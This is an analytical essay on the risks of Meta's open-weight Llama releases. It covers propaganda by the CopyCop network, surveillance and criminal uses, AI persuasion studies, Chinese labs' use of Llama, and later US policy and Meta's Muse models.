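In December 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan checked their prediction against a year of elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined all 78 cases of AI use in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. They estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which misinformation about the US election used cheap, conventional fakes seven times as often as AI.

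This is good evidence against the prediction that AI would swamp the 2024 elections, but weak evidence about Llama. The best-known cases were pictures, audio and video, and Llama 3 writes text. Readers can also spot a fake video of a politician more easily than a news article rewritten by a language model, so a database of known cases probably misses a lot of text. The cost estimate is also for a single item. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake video, but Marcus was worried about fakes produced in bulk, and a thousand videos at a few hundred dollars each would be a serious expense.

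*Generative Propaganda* (2025) also disputes part of the explanation. It found that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious because hiding it could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations, and that social context limits which material catches on. If so, deception was rare partly because candidates faced these risks, which are much smaller for a foreign intelligence service.

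### A Russian network changes models

The best evidence on text comes from one Russian-linked operation that used a closed model first and Llama later.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined DC Weekly, a fake American news site, in *Generative propaganda*, a separate study despite its title. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September the site mostly copied other outlets word for word. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite their stories with a slant, which became clear when published articles included the model's notes about its instructions. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the site's busier period before AI, and the range of topics widened. Readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

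The documented misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor were waiting for began about six months after their essay, and it involved a closed model, GPT-3. DC Weekly's earlier methods are also awkward for Marcus. The site had already been filling its pages almost for free by plagiarizing, so GPT-3 saved it less money than one might think. The model mainly let the site disguise the copying and borrow from mainstream outlets whose politics it didn't share.

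Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* tied DC Weekly to John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, and to a larger network that the cybersecurity company calls CopyCop. The network had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, and The Next Web (2024) reported that the company's analysts believed the network was using OpenAI's technology. In June, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found "little to no amplification" of the new AI-written material on social media.

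CopyCop then switched models, and its operators are probably now running altered, "uncensored" versions of Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model on their own servers, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to pay for the servers. The identification of the model is a reasonable inference. Dougan spoke in Moscow about an uncensored Llama, and showed French television a script for running models locally. A stray passage in one article also gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. That is two months before the cutoff of the Llama version the analysts matched it to, though models often get this date wrong.

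CopyCop set up at least 300 websites in 2025. Recorded Future says its false stories regularly attract real engagement on several platforms. But the stories that spread are mostly forged documents and videos of fake whistleblowers, which people prepare and friendly influencers promote. The news that Llama rewrites makes the websites look genuine. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had carried only recycled news.

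A closed model had already done this job for the same people, and probably did it better. Recorded Future thinks the uncensored versions follow instructions less reliably and lead to embarrassing mistakes, such as the model's comments to its operator being published. Llama gave CopyCop independence from the model's maker, which was the danger Blumenthal and Hawley had warned about. But without Llama, CopyCop could have used another small open model, so not all of even this advantage counts as marginal risk from Meta's release.

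### Surveillance and crime

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose operators were working on a tool to monitor social media in the West. They said in sales pitches that it would look for calls to protest about human rights in China and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. The model most often specified in the code for the analysis was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had ever run the tool.

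ChatGPT could surely have analysed the posts as well as a small Llama model, but OpenAI could have seen it happening. The operators still used ChatGPT to debug the code and polish the pitches, which is how they got caught. They also referred to models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, so they had alternatives to Llama.

The case also shows why counts of known misuse favour open models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that it was still banning Russian accounts in August 2026. These reports show that plenty of bad actors find closed models good enough, but they can't establish that fewer use Llama, because Meta has no logs to search.

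The evidence from criminals' tools is similar. The Record's *“WormGPT” for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025) covers chatbots sold to hackers. The ones it describes ran on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, rather than on Llama. A researcher told the outlet that xAI could in theory recognise the hackers' instructions to Grok and cut off their access, though they might keep coming back. Mistral can't cut off access to Mixtral in this way. In July 2024 Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggested in a post quoted by thezvi that attackers might start to prefer the largest Llama to GPT-4. The cases here don't support that, since those that involve Llama use the smallest version, which is cheap to run.

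### Small models can learn to persuade

Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for one serious exception in 2023. They thought the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation, which can be more persuasive than a message sent to everyone. Such persuasion would raise *r*, and their point about distribution wouldn't address it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular side and compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and at least a third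 of the effect remained a month later. Personalisation added less than half a point on average. Filling the conversation with facts and claims increased persuasion much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama shifted opinion by about 6 points in its ordinary form. The researchers then had a second model, trained on earlier conversations, choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the shift rose to about 9 points. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although a newer version reached almost 12.

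This is the most troubling finding for Meta's side, because it means an organisation doesn't need the largest models to persuade people, though it is less alarming than it sounds. The second model, which did the choosing, was itself a version of the closed GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on more than 56,000 conversations with participants whose change of opinion they had measured, and few propagandists could collect such data. The participants were also paid to start talking, and stayed for nine minutes on average, whereas CopyCop would still have a distribution problem, because it would have to find people willing to argue politics with its chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments included no comparison with human campaigning, so they can't show how much a chatbot would add to an election already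 full of advertisements.

Marcus was right that propagandists would use language models to produce more propaganda. So far the evidence doesn't support his larger fear, that the added volume would change elections, and very little of the recorded harm depended on Llama.

### What governments did

On 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised against immediate restrictions on models with widely available weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the agency to study these models. The NTIA judged the evidence too thin either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks and be ready to act if they grew.

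California's legislature went further that summer with SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing for the most expensive models. Taplin supported it and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made it federal policy to encourage open-source and open-weight models.

Neither the order nor the bill was aimed at the models in the cases above. The order concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and even the largest Llama 3.1 model took only 3.8 × 10²⁵. The 8-billion-weight version that CopyCop apparently runs took about 7 × 10²³, less than 1% of the threshold. A law strict enough to keep that version from CopyCop would have had to cover models that a hobbyist can run on a desktop computer.

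## Whether Llama helped China, and how both sides' positions shifted

Anyone can download Llama, including a foreign army. On 1 November 2024, in a story that Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), Reuters described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had built a model called ChatBIT by fine-tuning an early Llama with 13 billion weights to process intelligence and answer military questions. They wrote that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using it. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state aircraft maker with ties to the PLA, who had used Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare strategies.

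Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, noted that ChatBIT's makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) that most models are trained on.

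Pineau's comparison mixes two stages of training. The trillions of tokens go into the base model, which Meta had already paid to train, and fine-tuning needs far less data. If 100,000 records were enough to make a useful military assistant, most of its ability came from Meta's base model. Meta's better defence is that Chinese companies had released stronger open models by the time the paper appeared, so the PLA's researchers could have built much the same tool without Llama.

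### Marcus turns to China

Marcus had called open release a national security question in 2023, but his main example of harm then was misinformation. His emphasis changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best at a much lower cost. In *China just redefined the global AI race*, Marcus (2025) wrote that Congress should investigate how pivotal Meta's decision to open its models had been, and whether America would still have a lead if Meta had kept them closed. He added that DeepSeek had reportedly started by retraining Llama.

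He had earlier posed this as a question, but by 7 June 2026 he had written on X that Meta's "unilateral decision" had likely helped to catalyse China's AI industry.

"Helped to catalyse" is a much weaker claim than "pivotal", and Marcus himself gave reasons to doubt the stronger one in the 2025 article. He argued that American limits on chip exports had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less hardware. (He blamed the CHIPS Act, but that law mainly subsidises American chip-making, and the export limits are separate rules.) He also wrote that the techniques behind language models are too well understood for anyone to gain a decisive lead. If so, DeepSeek could have learned them without Meta.

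### What Chinese companies took from Llama

A company can use Llama in two ways. It can train the existing weights further, as ChatBIT's makers did, which saves most of the cost of building a model. Or it can copy only the design, meaning the arrangement of layers and calculations, and train new weights from scratch. This saves much less, because the company still has to collect the data and pay for the computing.

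Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama and its architecture, but that the country's best models did not depend on American ones for long. Christopher Manning, a co-author, had defended the release of the first LLaMA.

The best-known case is 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In November 2023, a user of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, noticed that 01.AI's model Yi-34B used Llama's design with some parts renamed. The company admitted an "oversight" and agreed to change the names to acknowledge its use of Llama, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. In February 2024, The New York Times said in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted that Chinese companies were "relying almost entirely on underlying systems from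 the United States" and that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models itself, replied that the Times had misread the Hugging Face discussion. 01.AI had used the same design as Llama 2 but had assembled its own English and Chinese data and trained its own weights. The design was also public knowledge. Of its four main departures from the original 2017 architecture, Google researchers had published two. The third, a way of tracking the positions of words, came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, in 2021. Chinese academics had helped to develop the fourth, a reordering of steps that makes training more reliable. Meta did not release Llama's training data or the software used to train it, which would have been the hardest parts to reproduce.

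This convincingly answers the charge that 01.AI simply repackaged Llama, but it doesn't show that Llama was worthless to the company. Meta had combined several published ideas and tested the result at great expense, and a start-up that copies a proven combination can skip some experiments. 01.AI was eight months old when the dispute began. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI built off open-source code matches American tech* that by mid-2024 the company's next model, Yi-Large, scored nearly as well as GPT-4o in chatbot tests.

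DeepSeek matters more for Marcus's argument, but the evidence that it relied heavily on Llama is weaker. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The interviewer observed that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture and asked why DeepSeek worked on its own. Liang answered that Llama's design was reasonable for launching an application quickly, but DeepSeek wanted to build artificial general intelligence with limited resources. He thought Llama was about two generations behind the best international work in efficiency.

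The results support him. In May 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek V2, which used a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word in a text to the others. This form needed 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual one. DeepSeek V2 cost about a seventh as much to run as the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which Meta had released a month earlier. Llama didn't have this advantage, so DeepSeek can't have copied it from Llama.

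In his account, Liang doesn't say what DeepSeek used in its first experiments, so Marcus's report about retraining Llama could still be true. But a head start in 2023 would explain little about R1, which came after at least a year of DeepSeek's own research. Liang also said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. This fits Marcus's explanation based on export controls better than the one based on Llama.

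Llama probably also helped Chinese developers by giving the field a common format. The Hugging Face user wanted 01.AI to rename the parts of Yi-34B because the model wouldn't otherwise work with the tools programmers had written for Llama. Zuckerberg had hoped that Llama would become an industry standard, and to some extent it did, but that also meant that once 01.AI made the change, anyone with those tools could switch from Llama to Yi with little effort.

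Many developers left Llama. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 to become the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. That same month, 63% of new modified models on the site were Chinese. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since nobody can count the copies that people run privately. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in research papers. Among papers that used a single model family, 22% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama.

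Marcus's June 2026 claim is likely true as he worded it. Llama saved some Chinese companies time in 2023, perhaps months, and gave their later models a ready market. The evidence doesn't show that China would be far behind today if Meta had kept the weights private. Alibaba was developing Qwen long before DeepSeek became famous, and Chinese engineers could read the same published research as everyone else.

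### LeCun's prediction

LeCun accepted part of this. When R1 appeared, he wrote on LinkedIn that DeepSeek had "profited from open research and open source", and he named Llama as an example (quoted in Capacity Media's *Meta’s AI chief*). But he said that people who took the news to mean China was surpassing the United States were misreading it. He thought it showed that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. DeepSeek had also published its work, so American companies could learn from it in turn.

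Marcus and LeCun agreed that Llama had helped DeepSeek but disagreed about whether that was harmful. LeCun's answer is reasonable for science, where one group's progress can help all the others. It is harder to reconcile with his 2023 claim to senators that American companies which shared their tools would improve faster than adversaries could catch up.

That prediction failed for open models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in early December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Labs can game such rankings, but a gap of 22 places is hard to explain that way. In July 2026, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Fortune (2026) that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built".

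LeCun could reply that his advice was never fairly tested, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed and Meta could hardly carry out a national strategy alone. That is true, but those closed companies kept America slightly ahead. If openness were the main source of speed, one would expect Meta to have led the American companies.

### Meta closes its best model, then opens it

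Meta became more cautious before it fell this far behind. In July 2025, a year after his letter in favour of open models, Zuckerberg published an essay on "personal superintelligence" saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He was also rebuilding the company's AI work. In June Meta had invested $15 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new effort. LeCun later said Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence" in the people behind Llama, according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*.

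LeCun's departure became public in November 2025. In June 2026, French Tech Journal reports, he said that his research laboratory had been drawn into short-term work for Llama, and that talk of restricting publications had contributed to his decision to leave. Openness was therefore one reason he left, but he also thought that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to work on something else.

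In January 2026, Marcus wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that neither Zuckerberg nor Wang knew more about AI than LeCun did, and that LeCun was right to leave Meta and pursue his own ideas. He still expected LeCun's new company to fail, partly because it would rely on another opaque neural network. He didn't mention Llama or open weights in the piece. The two men had come to share a low opinion of language models, but this didn't settle their disagreement about releasing them.

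Wang's group released its first model, the closed Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, which it had trained to imitate the larger Muse Spark. It used Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence without Llama's commercial restrictions. Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK welcomed this but pointed out that Meta had still not released the training data and code.

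Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. In Axios's *Zuckerberg*, he said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people discussed. He also warned that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he opposed restrictions on foreign open models and said the goal should be for American ones "to be the best globally".

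The argument about China had reversed. In 2023 LeCun said America should share its models because this would keep it ahead. In 2026 Zuckerberg said America should share them because China's were so good. Each claim may be right in its own circumstances, but together they recommend sharing whether America is ahead or behind, so China's progress can't count for or against it. The argument about centralised power doesn't have this problem, because it never depended on who was ahead.

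Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks", as Axios put it. It released them nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's announcement, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), confirms that this is the promised model. The model has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, yet it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares it only with American models, which does not rule out better Chinese ones.

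By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, because three days earlier the company had introduced what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models" and offered them through its own API. Meta was now selling access to its strongest models and releasing the weights of an older one, whereas in July 2024 it had released the weights of its strongest model the same day it announced the model.

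This is closer to the gradual deployment Marcus had recommended to senators in 2023 than anything Meta did with Llama. People used Muse Spark 1.2 on Meta's servers for at least two months, so Meta could find faults before it gave up control of the weights. The delay was a limited safety test, because people using the model on Meta's servers couldn't strip out its safeguards. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, but users can try to undo that too.

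Meta still made the release decision itself, although Marcus had asked for oversight from outside the company. It said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its own safety framework, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report on release day. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them. That does constrain managers, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

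### Marcus asks for more openness

Marcus responded to Muse Glimmer within hours, complaining that Meta had released too little. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, he compared open weights to a cake without the recipe. With only the weights, a developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts can't remove them and retrain it. A regulator can't check what the training data contains about bioweapons, and a scientist can't tell whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. He credited Zuckerberg with using the right term for Glimmer and criticised the New York Times for calling it open source, though he had used that term just as loosely in 2023.

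He is right about the difference, but he goes too far in saying that people can't use such a model "for proper science". The safety researchers who examined Llama 2 in 2023 did their work without its training data.

His demand is also hard to reconcile with his argument about China. EleutherAI's main point about 01.AI was that the company had to build its own data collection and training software because Meta hadn't published any. If Meta had released Llama 2 as Marcus's definition requires, 01.AI could have skipped much of that work. The parts Meta withheld were probably the ones that would have helped Chinese companies most.

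Marcus wrote the essay *China has all but caught up* in July, just after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model he considered largely on a par with the best American ones. In it, he went through the government's options. He dismissed a ban on open models as impractical, because people would go on sharing them on the dark web and in countries without a ban. Like Zuckerberg, he also opposed banning Chinese models, which he thought would raise prices and slow innovation.

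Marcus preferred making AI a global public good to trying to "win". He wanted to do this through an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, an idea he had been proposing since 2016. He also suggested that we "outlaw closed source AI", by which he meant that companies should have to share their weights, designs and training data with accredited scientists and research organisations, though not necessarily with the general public. The suggestion was therefore not the complete reversal it sounds like.

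Most of this follows from his earlier view. A legal duty to share models with accredited researchers would give scientists the access he wanted for them in May 2023 without releasing the models to everyone, and companies would no longer decide alone. His opposition to a ban also fits, since a ban can't recall weights that are already public.

If the United States should give up trying to win, it is hard to see why Marcus considers helping China catch up such a serious mistake. He had never put much value on the American lead. In January 2025 he wrote that reaching GPT-5 first might bring better boilerplate text but "not military genius". He could still argue that Meta was wrong to risk a lead the government wanted to keep, whatever he thought of it himself. His complaint would then be about who made the decision, which was his best argument in 2023.

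A model shared under his proposal could also leak. Meta restricted the first LLaMA to vetted researchers, and it leaked after a week. His proposal would give access to all accredited scientists, probably a much larger group, and any of them could leak the model. A leak would matter less for a model no better than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. For a stronger closed model, it would amount to an open release that no public body had approved. Requiring scientists to study the files on computers controlled by the company or a regulator could prevent this.
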